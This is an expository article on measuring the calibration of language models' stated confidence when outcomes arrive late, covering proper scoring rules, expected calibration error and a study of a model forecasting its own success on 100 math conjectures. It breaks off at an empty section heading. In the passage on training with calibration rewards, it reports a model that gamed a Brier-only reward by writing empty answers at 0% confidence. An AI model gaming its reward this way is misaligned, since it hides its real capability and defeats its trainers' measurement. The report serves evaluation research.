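# Measuring the calibration of confidence stated by language models when outcomes arrive late

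## What is measured: a stated probability, an event and a wait

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can state a probability for a claim, such as an 80% chance that a proof is correct or a 30% chance of a recession by next summer. These probabilities are calibrated if they match how often the claims turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the claims given a probability of 80% should be true. For quiz questions, anyone with the answer key can check this immediately. For a forecast, a medical prognosis or a research plan, the answer may come weeks or years later, or never, and people act on the probability in the meantime. Measuring calibration in these cases requires a stated probability, the claim it applies to, and some account of when people will learn whether the claim was true.

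Verbalised confidence is a probability, or a phrase standing for one, that a model writes in its answer. Confidence can also be derived from the probabilities that a model computes internally, if researchers have access to them. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to every candidate for the next one. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) measured both kinds of confidence. For verbalised confidence, it had the model answer first and then state the probability that its guess was correct, as a number between 0 and 1. For the internal kind, it showed the model a question with a proposed answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and divided the probability of the token "True" by the combined probability of "True" and "False". Models can also state confidence in words. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language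 Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) offers ten phrases, from "No chance" for 0–10% to "Almost certain" for 90–100%.

A model's stated confidence can differ widely from its token probabilities. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), average stated confidence on a set of ten-choice exam questions was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than the token probabilities for the same answers. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that users see only the text. The same is true of most programs that act on a model's output. An evaluation of what users can rely on therefore has to judge the stated confidence.

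The event is the claim that the stated probability, p, refers to. Its outcome, y, is 1 if the claim turned out true and 0 if it did not. Some events happen in the world, such as an eruption or an election result, while others concern the model's own success. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for their chance of succeeding before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted 77% success but succeeded 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) calls estimates made before any attempt "in-advance" confidence and treats them as the basis for deciding whether a costly attempt is worth starting.

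Not every claim can serve as an event. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who co-led the Good Judgment Project in a large forecasting tournament, uses what he calls the clairvoyance test, which requires that people be able to settle the question within a certain time and with no room for debate. "Will China become more aggressive?" fails the test. A question about a clash between Chinese and Japanese forces around particular islands comes much closer to passing, though Tetlock concedes in *Edge Master Class 2015* (Tetlock, 2015) that it also matters less to policymakers. A speaker in an earlier class of the course (Edge, 2015) complained that nobody can assess the accuracy of pundits who specify no conditions, time frame or likelihood.

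### Calibration and discrimination

The standard definition of calibration comes from weather forecasting. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid wrote that a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30% of the events to which he assigns a 30% probability occur, and likewise for every other probability he uses. Dawid recognized that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. If it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella, because wet and dry days get the same number. The share of events in a set that turn out true is the set's base rate. A forecaster who always states the base rate is calibrated but has no discrimination, which is the tendency to give true claims higher confidence than false ones.

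A forecaster can also discriminate perfectly while being badly calibrated. If 30 of 100 claims are true, and a forecaster gives every true claim 60% and every false one 55%, both numbers are badly wrong as probabilities, because all the claims at 60% are true and none of those at 55% are. Yet a reader who noticed the pattern could use the two numbers to separate the true claims from the false without error, even though they are only five points apart.

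Even experts can confuse calibration with discrimination. In the published transcript of Tetlock's class, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes someone who gives .6 to all events that happen and .4 to all that do not, and he calls that person's calibration perfect and discrimination miserable. Read literally, the example shows perfect discrimination and poor calibration. Tetlock took up the remark but described a different forecaster, one whose 60% claims come true 60% of the time and whose 40% claims come true 40% of the time. That forecaster is calibrated but discriminates weakly.

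Calibration is a property of a set of claims. A single claim stated with 70% confidence that turns out false is no evidence of miscalibration, since three in ten such claims should be false. Judging calibration therefore requires many known outcomes, which is why having to wait for them is a problem.

### Three kinds of wait

An outcome is pending until somebody knows it, and then it is settled. The lead time is the time between a statement and its deadline or outcome. How an outcome becomes settled depends on the event, and Lehmann (2025) draws the main distinction between kinds of event in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*.

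Some outcomes, such as an election result, the temperature on a given day or a quarter's economic growth, become known on a fixed date. Lehmann calls these events time-fixed. Claims about such an event resolve on the same date whether they are true or false, so a researcher who waits until then can check all of them.

Time-varying events can happen at any point before a deadline. Examples include natural disasters, deaths and technological milestones, as well as a question on the forecasting platform Metaculus about whether the United States would relist the gray wolf as threatened or endangered before 2030. A "yes" can arrive on any day, but a "no" usually has to wait for the deadline. In 2008 the US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California. In 2019 an earthquake sequence with magnitudes up to 7.1 struck Ridgecrest, in an area where the forecast probability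 of an earthquake above magnitude 6.7 was below 10%. For areas that have had no such earthquake, nobody can record a "no" before 2038. A "no" can sometimes come early, however. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) gives the example of a person tipped to become a company's next chief executive. The question would be settled before the deadline if someone else were appointed, or if the candidate went to prison or died. Deciding how to treat forecasts that are still pending when scoring starts is a separate and difficult problem.

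Some claims may never be checked. Hoga and Lehmann begin with events for which we do not know "when, or if" they will occur. Without a deadline, the claim that a volcano will eject more than 100 cubic kilometres of material can be proved true but never false. Other claims have no yes-or-no outcome. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that an open-ended request can have many valid replies, which makes it unclear what "correct" means.

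Mathematicians may never prove or refute a given conjecture, so a claim that it is true may also stay unchecked for good. But the claim "this model will prove or refute the conjecture by 1 September" can be checked on that date.

### One hundred conjectures

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested claims of that sort in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, using OpenAI's large language model GPT-5.6 Sol in the version they call ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, OpenAI had used GPT-5.6 Sol to settle a mathematical problem that had been open for more than half a century.

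The team asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, the field that uses differential equations to study curved spaces and surfaces. The model had to be at least 50% confident of resolving each one in one or two focused sessions. To keep it from choosing only easy targets, the team asked for 50 lesser-known problems and 50 moderately well-known ones. The list was ready on 12 August 2026. For each problem, the model stated the probability, between 50% and 99%, that it would find a complete proof or counterexample.

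Until 1 September, instances of the same model family tried to solve all 100 problems, using web search and symbolic and numerical computation, with several instances working in parallel. A separate instance checked each claimed solution. The team also wrote the accepted solutions in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step of a proof. This makes the successes unusually well documented, although the Lean files for several of the harder proofs assume certain geometric facts because Lean's mathematical library does not yet contain them.

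Thirteen problems were excluded. Eight were no longer open when the model stated its probabilities, because it had solved two while compiling the list and published work had already settled the other six. Five more had defective statements. Three did not pose a clear true-or-false question. For the other two, the model produced answers that were correct but did not address the intended problem. One statement allowed a parameter to be zero, where the equation holds automatically, and the other omitted a technical condition of the original conjecture.

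That left 87 problems. The model solved 9, others closed 3 after the forecasts, and 75 remained open. The 3 that others closed count as failures because the event being forecast was a solution by this model.

Removing two problems because of the answers they received can be objected to, since an error in a problem's statement is noticed when the model exploits it, and similar errors may remain undetected among the 75. The effect on the totals is small, though. If we put all five defective problems back, the count is 9 of 92 with the two misdirected answers as failures and 11 of 92 with them as successes. With no corrections at all, the count is 13 of 100. The average stated probability stays close to 62% in every case.

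Khaitan and colleagues sort the 87 problems into five bands by stated probability:

| Stated probability | Problems | Mean stated probability | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0.0% |
| All | 87 | 61.7% | 9 | 10.3% |

Almost half the problems are in the lowest band, and only one is in the highest. For that problem, the model reduced the conjecture to a set of inequalities but could not prove them. For a problem at 85%, it reduced the conjecture to two conditions on the signs of certain quantities but got no further. Both problems have y = 0 because a yes-or-no outcome gives no credit for partial progress, however valuable a mathematician might find it.

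The table also has no data on probabilities below 50%, because the model discarded problems it rated lower. The nine solutions are not independent, since one argument solved two linked problems and another solved three. Eight of the nine belong to the lesser-known half of the list, and the literature was not searched uniformly, so the model may have rediscovered some existing result. The paper does not report the prompts, or how many tokens, attempts and agents went into each problem. If more effort went into the problems that the model had rated highly, some of the rise in the last column between the lowest band and the 80s reflects that effort rather than the model's foresight.

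### Fixing the event in advance

The missing record of effort also creates a more basic problem, because it leaves the event itself partly undefined. The team asked about one or two focused sessions, the catalogue of problems described an investigator working for several weeks, and the actual campaign spread 20 days over 100 problems. These events need different probabilities, because more time can only raise the chance of a solution. The comparison makes the model look better than it should if the campaign spent more than two sessions on most problems, and worse than it should if the stated numbers referred to weeks of undivided work. Only a very large correction would close the gap of about 50 points between stated and observed success, but the much smaller differences between neighbouring bands could easily depend on the correction.

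Computation matters as much as calendar time. After one of its models had disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry, OpenAI measured its models' success rate on the same problem with different amounts of computation. The claim "the model can solve this" is therefore incomplete without a computation budget. Khaitan and colleagues accept this and describe their results as outcomes of an exploratory campaign rather than success rates under a fixed budget.

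The same reasoning applies to the 75 open problems. They count as failures because they were not solved by 1 September, although nobody has shown that the model could not solve them. A proof on 2 September would not change their outcomes. If researchers could move the deadline, they could control the result by extending the campaign until the success rate looked respectable or by stopping it right after a lucky week.

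The list of problems should also be set in advance. When OpenAI announced that an internal version of its next model had solved ten long-standing problems for less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) wrote on his blog that there was no news of how many other problems OpenAI had spent the same amount on without solving. The announcement would have been the same whether the model had attempted ten problems or a thousand. The 100-conjecture study avoids this because its list and probabilities date from 12 August and every failure remains visible.

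### What the measures take from the table

Three families of measures can evaluate this record. Proper scoring rules, of which the Brier score and the log score are the best known, use the 87 individual pairs of p and y instead of the bands. They give each pair a penalty that increases with the probability the model placed on what did not happen. A forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability.

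Two methods compare stated confidence with observed frequency in each band. The reliability diagram plots the mean stated probability against the share solved, and the expected calibration error averages the gap between them.

Correlation and ranking measures show whether the nine solved problems tended to receive higher probabilities than the 78 unsolved ones. The most common, AUROC, uses only the order of the probabilities, so halving every one would not change it.

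## The case for proper scoring rules

Suppose a model states a 70% chance that a proof attempt will succeed, and three weeks later it does. With a proper scoring rule, an evaluator can assign that statement a penalty as soon as the outcome is known, without waiting for similar statements. The forecaster's score is the average penalty over many statements. The rule is proper because forecasters cannot lower their expected score by stating a probability they do not believe.

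*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes prediction tournaments that the mathematics department at the University of York has run for many years for football's World Cup and European championship. Entrants submit probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for each match. The organiser wants them to submit what they actually think, but some natural-looking scoring formulas give them a reason to submit something else.

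### Why the honest report is best

Let q be the true probability of an event and p the stated one. The Brier penalty is (p − y)². With probability q the event happens and the penalty is (1 − p)²; otherwise it is p². The expected penalty is therefore

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q),

as multiplying out both sides confirms. The term q(1 − q) does not contain p, so nothing the forecaster writes can change it. The term (p − q)² is zero when p = q and positive everywhere else, which makes it the exact expected cost of a false report. For an event with a 70% chance, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 90% costs 0.25.

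The log penalty is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it does not. Subtracting the expected penalty of the honest report from that of the report p leaves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. To show that it is never negative, we can use the fact that ln x ≤ x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x to p/q and then to (1 − p)/(1 − q) gives

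q ln(p/q) + (1 − q) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ (p − q) + (q − p) = 0,

and the divergence is the left-hand side with its sign reversed. In the example of a 70% event stated at 90%, the extra cost is about 0.15 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Both rules are strictly proper, because any report other than q costs something.

The algebra works unchanged if q stands for the forecaster's own belief instead of a "true probability", and it then shows that forecasters expect their best score from reporting what they believe. Reading q as belief helps because it is odd to assign a true probability to a conjecture that a given campaign either will or will not settle. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) raises the same difficulty about a model's answer to a question, which is either right or wrong once the model has written it. In both cases, a forecaster with limited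 information or computing time can still be unsure.

Proper scoring rules give forecasters an incentive to report the probabilities they believe, but that incentive has no effect on a language model that never receives its score. The rules are still useful for evaluation. If two models forecast the same events, the one whose stated probabilities are closer in mean square to the true probabilities has the lower expected Brier score, whether or not it was trained on that score.

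### Absolute error and the Brier Index

The most obvious penalty is the absolute difference between p and y. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p = q + p(1 − 2q), which is linear in p and so is always lowest at p = 0 or p = 1. For the event with a 70% chance, the expected penalty is 0.42 for an honest report and only 0.30 for a report of 100%. Forecasters therefore minimize their expected penalty by reporting 100% whenever their belief is above one half and 0% whenever it is below.

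A proper score can also stop being proper when someone transforms it to make it easier to read. Few readers find the Brier score intuitive, because it is in squared units. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, proposed the Brier Index, which is 1 minus the square root of the Brier score, expressed as a percentage. Perfect forecasts score 100%, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 50%. On ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasting, they reported 70.6% for superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments) and 67.9% for the best language-model systems.

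Their post first argued that the index "is also strictly proper" because it rises whenever the Brier score falls. Kučinskas and colleagues withdrew the claim on 5 March 2026, after two readers objected. With a single question, the square root of (p − y)² is the absolute error, so the index creates the same incentive to state 0% or 100%. More generally, the average of a square root is not the square root of the average, so minimising the expected Brier score and maximising the expected index can require different forecasts. Multiplying a proper score by a positive constant or adding a constant keeps it proper, but a curved transformation may not.

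The damage shrinks with more questions because the average Brier score varies less. For ten independent questions that each have a 70% chance, the best uniform report is about 72%. The ForecastBench ranking did not change because the benchmark averages the Brier scores first and then transforms the average. If it had transformed each question's score before averaging, it would have ranked models by absolute error.

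Prizes can distort reports in the same way. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, with the presidential election at even odds. The forecaster can bet on one winner and make every other forecast conditional on that guess. If the election determines the answer to every question, honest forecasts of 50% always score 0.25, while the gambler scores 0 or 1 with equal chance, which is twice as bad on average. Only the gambler, though, can beat a rival who scores 0.20. The Brier score is still proper here, but first place on a leaderboard is a nonlinear function of it, so a developer who cares only about first place has a reason to gamble.

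### Murphy's decomposition

In 1973 Allan Murphy showed how to split a Brier score into parts that describe different qualities of the forecasts. Put all statements with the same stated probability into one group. Group k contains nₖ of the N statements, all with probability pₖ, and a share fₖ of them turn out true. The mean penalty within the group is

(pₖ − fₖ)² + fₖ(1 − fₖ),

by the same algebra as in the proof above, with fₖ in place of q. The term fₖ(1 − fₖ) is the variance of the outcomes inside the group. If b is the base rate of the whole set, the total variance b(1 − b) equals the average variance inside the groups plus the variance of the group frequencies around b. Substituting this gives

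Brier score = Σ(nₖ/N)(pₖ − fₖ)² − Σ(nₖ/N)(fₖ − b)² + b(1 − b).

Murphy called these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures calibration error, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution measures how much the share of true claims differs between groups, which is one way to express discrimination. Uncertainty depends only on the events, so it is the same for everyone who forecasts them.

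The 87 conjectures that Khaitan and colleagues scored give the following values, with the five bands as groups and b = 9/87:

| Stated probability | Problems | (pₖ − fₖ)² | (fₖ − b)² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 0.228 | 0.003 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 0.323 | 0.003 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 0.300 | 0.005 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 0.203 | 0.074 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0.810 | 0.011 |
| Weighted mean | 87 | 0.267 | 0.010 |

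Uncertainty is 0.103 × 0.897, or 0.093, and the three terms combine to 0.267 − 0.010 + 0.093 = 0.350. Khaitan and colleagues report 0.351 from the individual problems. The two figures differ slightly because the statements within a band vary.

Miscalibration accounts for about three quarters of that score. If all the stated probabilities had been correct, the expected score would have been the average of p(1 − p), about 0.225. Simple alternatives give an idea of how bad 0.351 is:

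| Forecast for the 87 problems | Brier score | Log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| The model's stated probabilities | 0.351 | 0.91 |
| 50% for every problem | 0.250 | 0.69 |
| The base rate, 10.3%, for every problem | 0.093 | 0.33 |
| Each band's own share solved | 0.083 | 0.29 |

The log scores are calculated from the band averages, so the model's log score could differ slightly if calculated from the individual problems. On both scores, the model does worse than someone who knows no geometry and writes 50% every time.

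The last two rows use hindsight, since nobody knew on 12 August that one problem in ten would be solved, but they help to separate the model's faults. The bottom row shows what would remain after recalibration, which replaces each stated number with the frequency observed for such statements. Nearly all of the excess penalty disappears, but the result is only 0.010 better than the base rate. Part of that gain is luck, because with five bands and 87 problems, a model with no discrimination would still show a resolution of about 0.004 by chance.

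A skill score expresses such comparisons as 1 minus the ratio of the forecaster's score to a reference score. A value of 1 is perfect, 0 matches the reference, and negative values are worse than the reference. The model's Brier skill is about −0.4 against a constant forecast of 50% and −2.8 against the base rate. The skill score remains proper if the evaluator fixes the reference score in advance, because it is then only a rescaled Brier score. If the evaluator computes the reference from the outcomes, the divisor depends on them, and honest reports may no longer be exactly optimal in a small set.

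### How the Brier and log scores differ

The Brier and log scores behave similarly in the middle of the probability scale but differ near 0 and 1. When a model states probability p and the true probability is q, the expected extra penalty is (p − q)² under the Brier score and, for small errors, about (p − q)² divided by 2q(1 − q) under the log score. The log penalty is therefore about twice the Brier penalty when the true probability is 50%, and about 50 times the Brier penalty when it is 1%.

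A model that rates a 1% chance of disaster at 0.01% and a fair coin's chance of heads at 50.99% is off by 0.99 percentage points in both cases. Each error adds about 0.0001 to the expected penalty under the Brier score. Under the log score, the coin toss error adds 0.0002 and the disaster error adds 0.036, more than a hundred times as much. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing the disaster would prefer the log score, because the model has understated the risk a hundredfold.

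The log penalty for a wrong "100%" is infinite, whereas a Brier penalty never exceeds 1. A single such error therefore makes the average log penalty infinite, however good the other statements are. This is a practical problem for language models. Damani and colleagues found that a model trained only to answer correctly almost always stated a confidence between 0.9 and 1.0.

Evaluators usually respond by clipping extreme reports to limits such as 1% and 99% before scoring them. The clipped score is still proper, but no longer strictly proper. For an event with a true chance of 0.2%, any report from 0% to 1% gets the same score, so an honest report is still optimal, but so are the others in that range. The published average also depends on the limits. The penalty for a wrong "100%" is 4.6 nats when the upper limit is 99% and 13.8 nats when it is 99.9999%, so evaluators should report the limits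 with the score.

Capping only the penalty is a mistake because a false claim of certainty can then score better than an honest report. Suppose the evaluator leaves the reported probabilities unchanged but limits the penalty to 4.6 nats. For an event with a 2% chance, honestly reporting 2% has an expected penalty of 0.098 nats. Reporting 0% incurs no penalty if the event doesn't happen and 4.6 nats if it does, for an expected penalty of 0.092 nats.

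The Brier and log scores also suit different users. Suppose a user acts on a claim whenever its stated probability is at least t, and loses t by acting on a false claim or 1 − t by failing to act on a true one. Acting is then worthwhile exactly when the true probability exceeds t. If we know nothing about the threshold and average over all values from 0 to 1 equally, the expected loss is p²/2 for a false claim stated at p and (1 − p)²/2 for a true one, which is half the Brier penalty. Weighting the thresholds by 1/(t(1 − t)) instead gives the log penalty. The Brier score therefore suits a public whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, while the log score gives most weight to people who act on very small probabilities or require near-certainty.

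A mathematician who attempted only conjectures rated at 80% or more would have taken on nine of the 87 and seen three solved. Counting 0.8 for each of the six failures and 0.2 for each of the six missed successes, the total loss is 6.0, compared with 1.8 for attempting nothing. At every threshold from about 10% to 90%, a user would have done better to ignore the model's numbers and attempt nothing than to take them literally.

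### Training models on a score

A proper scoring rule gives a reason to state honest probabilities, so developers can use it as a training signal. They usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, which means a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), in which the model states a confidence p after its answer and receives a reward of y − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

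When the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a model gains nothing by giving up on hard questions. If an answer has chance q of being correct and the model states confidence p = q, the expected reward is q − q(1 − q) = q². This rises with q, so the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward.

A log penalty in the same formula does not have this property. It makes the expected reward negative for any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct, while a deliberately wrong answer stated with 0% confidence earns exactly zero. Damani and colleagues tested this on an artificial task in which the model could either guess the next draw from five options or give an invalid answer. The model trained with the log penalty almost always gave the invalid answer at 0% confidence, while the model trained with the Brier penalty kept guessing and was right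 34.4% of the time.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a set whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. For two thirds of the training questions, the team removed one or both of the paragraphs that the model needed, so that it would meet questions it could not answer reliably. The results on HotpotQA were as follows:

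| Training reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier (RLCR) | 62.1% | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| Correctness and log | 59.5% | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.68 |
| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | – |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model that stated 62% confidence in every answer would have scored about 0.235, so most of the improvement could have come from learning a single number. The rise in AUROC from 0.50, which is chance level, shows that the model also learned something about individual answers.

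The bottom row comes from a model that already answered well and was then trained with only the Brier reward. It learned to write empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned it a perfect score. The proof still holds because it compares different reports about the same event. A model that writes its own answer also chooses the event, and it can choose one that is certain not to happen. Any forecaster who picks the questions can exploit the same loophole. Khaitan and colleagues closed it with their 50% minimum.

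The improvement carried over imperfectly to other material. On six sets of questions unlike the training data, the calibration error averaged 0.21 with RLCR, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.40 for the original model. In a separate run on mathematics problems, RLCR reduced the error from 0.26 to 0.10. Most of the benefit came from the reward. Prompting the correctness-only model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a number reduced its error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. A later method, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the same reward of correctness minus a Brier penalty and also draws on confidence that the model expresses during its reasoning.

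*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the Brier score without reinforcement learning. After the model has written its answer and the word "Confidence", the method takes the probability the model gives to each possible next number from 0 to 100. It averages the Brier penalties these numbers would incur, weighted by their probabilities, and fine-tunes the model to reduce this average. By the identity proved earlier, each number's expected penalty is its squared distance from q plus a constant. The average is therefore lowest, in expectation, when the model puts all the probability on the number nearest to q.

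Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA and tested them on that set and four others. The average calibration error fell from 0.277 to 0.108 for Llama and from 0.439 to 0.188 for Ministral, but only from 0.378 to 0.287 for Qwen. The results include exceptions to the consistent improvement over rival methods that they report. For Qwen, for example, averaging several stated confidences gave a lower error than their method on one set of reasoning questions (0.123 against 0.182).

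These experiments show that a proper score can change the confidence a model states. They all used questions with answer keys, so the reward came within moments of the model's statement. For a forecast about 2030, the developer would have to wait until 2030 for the reward or find a substitute.

### Objections

Critics complain that a proper scoring rule mixes several qualities into a single number. Suppose half the claims in a set are true. A forecaster who says 50% every time is calibrated but can't separate true claims from false ones, and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Another who says 100% for half the claims and 0% for the rest, and is right three times in four, separates them fairly well but is badly overconfident, and also scores 0.25. Misreadings of the Brier score are common enough in medicine that *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) sets out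 to correct them for clinical researchers.

Murphy's decomposition addresses most of this complaint. The constant forecaster's reliability and resolution terms are both zero, while the overconfident forecaster's are both 0.0625. Recalibration would lower the overconfident forecaster's score to 0.1875. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images showed cancerous blood cells. Among those who had practised with an AI system's cautious probabilities, the reliability term fell from about 0.063 to 0.041. Their resolution rose slightly, but not clearly more than in the other groups. The total Brier score would not have shown that the benefit was mainly in calibration. Unlike the total score, however, the decomposition requires grouping statements, and its terms are noisy when the groups are small.

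Another criticism concerns rare events. Paleka and colleagues argue that the Brier score overemphasises questions with a high base rate, but the emphasis peaks at a base rate of 50% and declines towards both ends. A perfect forecaster improves on always forecasting the base rate by 0.25 when that rate is 50%, but by only 0.0475 when it is 5%. In a mixed set of questions, small differences on those with base rates near 50% can therefore obscure skill on the rare events.

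The Brier score can give too little credit for partial skill at forecasting rare events. Suppose a forecaster can divide events with a 5% base rate into equal halves with true chances of 1% and 9%. This improves the Brier score by 0.0016, the same as dividing even-odds events into equal halves with chances of 46% and 54%, although the ninefold difference in risk is usually far more useful to know. Under the log score, the gain on the rare events is six times as large as on the even-odds ones. Evaluators who care about rare events can therefore use the log score, which is also proper, or report separate skill scores for rare and common events. This problem is a good reason not to rely on one pooled Brier score, but it does not count against proper scoring in general.

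The last objection is that models with similar calibration error can differ greatly in their value to a decision-maker, as Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) point out in *BAS*. In an invented example, two models answer 100 questions each. One states 85% every time and gets 80 right. The other states 80% for 95 answers, of which 76 are right, and 99% for five that are all wrong. Both have an ECE of about 0.05, but someone who acts only on near-certain answers would never act on the first model's answers and would be wrong every time they acted on the second's.

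Wu and colleagues propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which they derive from a choice between using an answer and abstaining. A correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence the user requires. Averaged over all t, a correct answer stated with confidence p scores p, and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p), which falls without limit as p approaches 1. They tested twelve models, including GPT-4o, which got 11.7% right on a set of competition mathematics problems and scored −5.06. Its wrong answers scored, on average, about the same as a wrong answer stated with 99.9% confidence. The open model GPT-oss got 75.0% of the problems right and scored 0.57.

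This is a strong argument against judging models by calibration error alone, but hardly one against proper scoring. Wu and colleagues prove that their own score is highest in expectation when the stated confidence equals the true probability, so it is also a proper rule, with extra weight on users with high thresholds. The Brier score also separates the two invented models (0.163 against 0.201), as does the log score (0.51 against 0.71).

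Proper rules can still rank the same models differently. If two models each get 80 of 100 answers right, and one always states 90% while the other always states 70%, their Brier scores are both 0.17. The log score and the Behavioral Alignment Score rank the model that states 70% higher, because both penalise overconfidence near the top of the scale more heavily. Propriety does not determine which rule to use, so an evaluator has to decide whose errors matter most, preferably before seeing the results.

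## The case for comparing stated confidence with observed frequency

A mathematician who finds "80%" beside a conjecture on the model's list can interpret it by checking how the model did on problems with similar ratings. The model gave eight problems a confidence between 80% and 89%, and it solved three of them. The list's Brier score of 0.351 is less helpful because it averages over all 87 problems and mixes calibration with discrimination. Supporters of calibration measures argue that only a record of similar statements shows what a stated number has meant in practice.

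Calibration also lets people act on a number without knowing anything else about the forecaster. If 80% of the claims stated at 80% come true, then 80% is the best estimate for someone who knows only the stated number. If the forecaster is miscalibrated, people have to correct the number before using it. Dawid mentions the usual suggestion that if it has rained on only 20% of the days with a 30% forecast, the public might do best to read "30%" as 20%.

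Dawid also expressed his definition of calibration as a calibration curve, which plots the share of claims that came true against their stated probability. A well-calibrated forecaster's curve lies on the diagonal. Dawid pointed out that the definition requires neither repeated trials under constant conditions nor a "true" probability for any single day, so it suits conjectures, each of which is a one-off. But it applies to an infinite sequence of forecasts, and evaluators have only a few dozen or a few hundred.

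### From the conjecture table to an ECE of 0.513

A reliability diagram is a finite version of Dawid's curve. A diagram for the 87 problems that Khaitan and colleagues scored would have one point for each of the five bands of stated probability, with the band's mean stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share solved on the vertical axis. The two are equal along the diagonal. Points below it mean that the model overstated its chances, and all five points would lie below it.

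The expected calibration error averages the vertical distances to the diagonal, weighted by the number of statements in each band. With nₖ of the N statements in band k, a mean stated probability of pₖ and a share fₖ that came true,

ECE = Σ(nₖ/N)|pₖ − fₖ|.

| Stated probability | Point (stated, solved) | Gap | Problems | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | (52.5%, 4.8%) | 0.477 | 42 | 0.2305 |
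| 60–69% | (62.1%, 5.3%) | 0.568 | 19 | 0.1241 |
| 70–79% | (72.4%, 17.6%) | 0.548 | 17 | 0.1070 |
| 80–89% | (82.5%, 37.5%) | 0.450 | 8 | 0.0414 |
| 90–99% | (90.0%, 0.0%) | 0.900 | 1 | 0.0103 |
| All | | | 87 | 0.513 |

The lowest band contributes almost half of the total because it contains almost half of the problems. The top band has the largest gap but adds little to the total because it contains only one problem.

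Because every gap has the same sign, the ECE equals the difference between the average stated probability and the overall success rate. The stated probabilities add up to 53.67 expected solutions, the model found 9, and the difference divided by 87 is 0.513. Khaitan and colleagues calculate that if the stated probabilities had been right and the outcomes independent, the chance of nine or fewer solutions would have been about 1 in 10²⁴. The outcomes were not fully independent, since some solutions shared an argument, but no plausible amount of dependence would explain so large a difference.

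### Signed and root-mean-square errors

ECE measures the size of the typical gap but not its direction. The signed calibration error omits the absolute values, so it equals the mean stated probability minus the base rate. A positive value means the forecaster expected more claims to come true than did. For the conjectures it is +0.513, the same as the ECE.

The signed error can be zero even when the expected calibration error (ECE) is large. Suppose a forecaster states 90% for 50 claims, of which 70% come true, and 10% for another 50, of which 30% come true. The signed error is zero because the two gaps cancel, while the ECE is 0.20. Forecasters whose probabilities are too extreme at both ends often produce this pattern, so a signed error near zero is weak evidence of calibration.

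The root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root. Its square is the reliability term of Murphy's decomposition. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, which is useful when a few statements are badly wrong. The two invented models from the previous section both have an ECE of about 0.05, but their root-mean-square errors are 0.05 and 0.22. The second is higher because that model stated 99% confidence in five wrong answers.

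The root-mean-square error is never smaller than the ECE, and the two are equal only if every gap has the same size. For the conjectures, the root-mean-square error is 0.517 and the ECE is 0.513, so the model was too confident by nearly the same amount across the bands that contain most of the problems. A reader could correct most of the error by subtracting about 50 points from every stated confidence.

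### Why a perfect forecaster scores above zero

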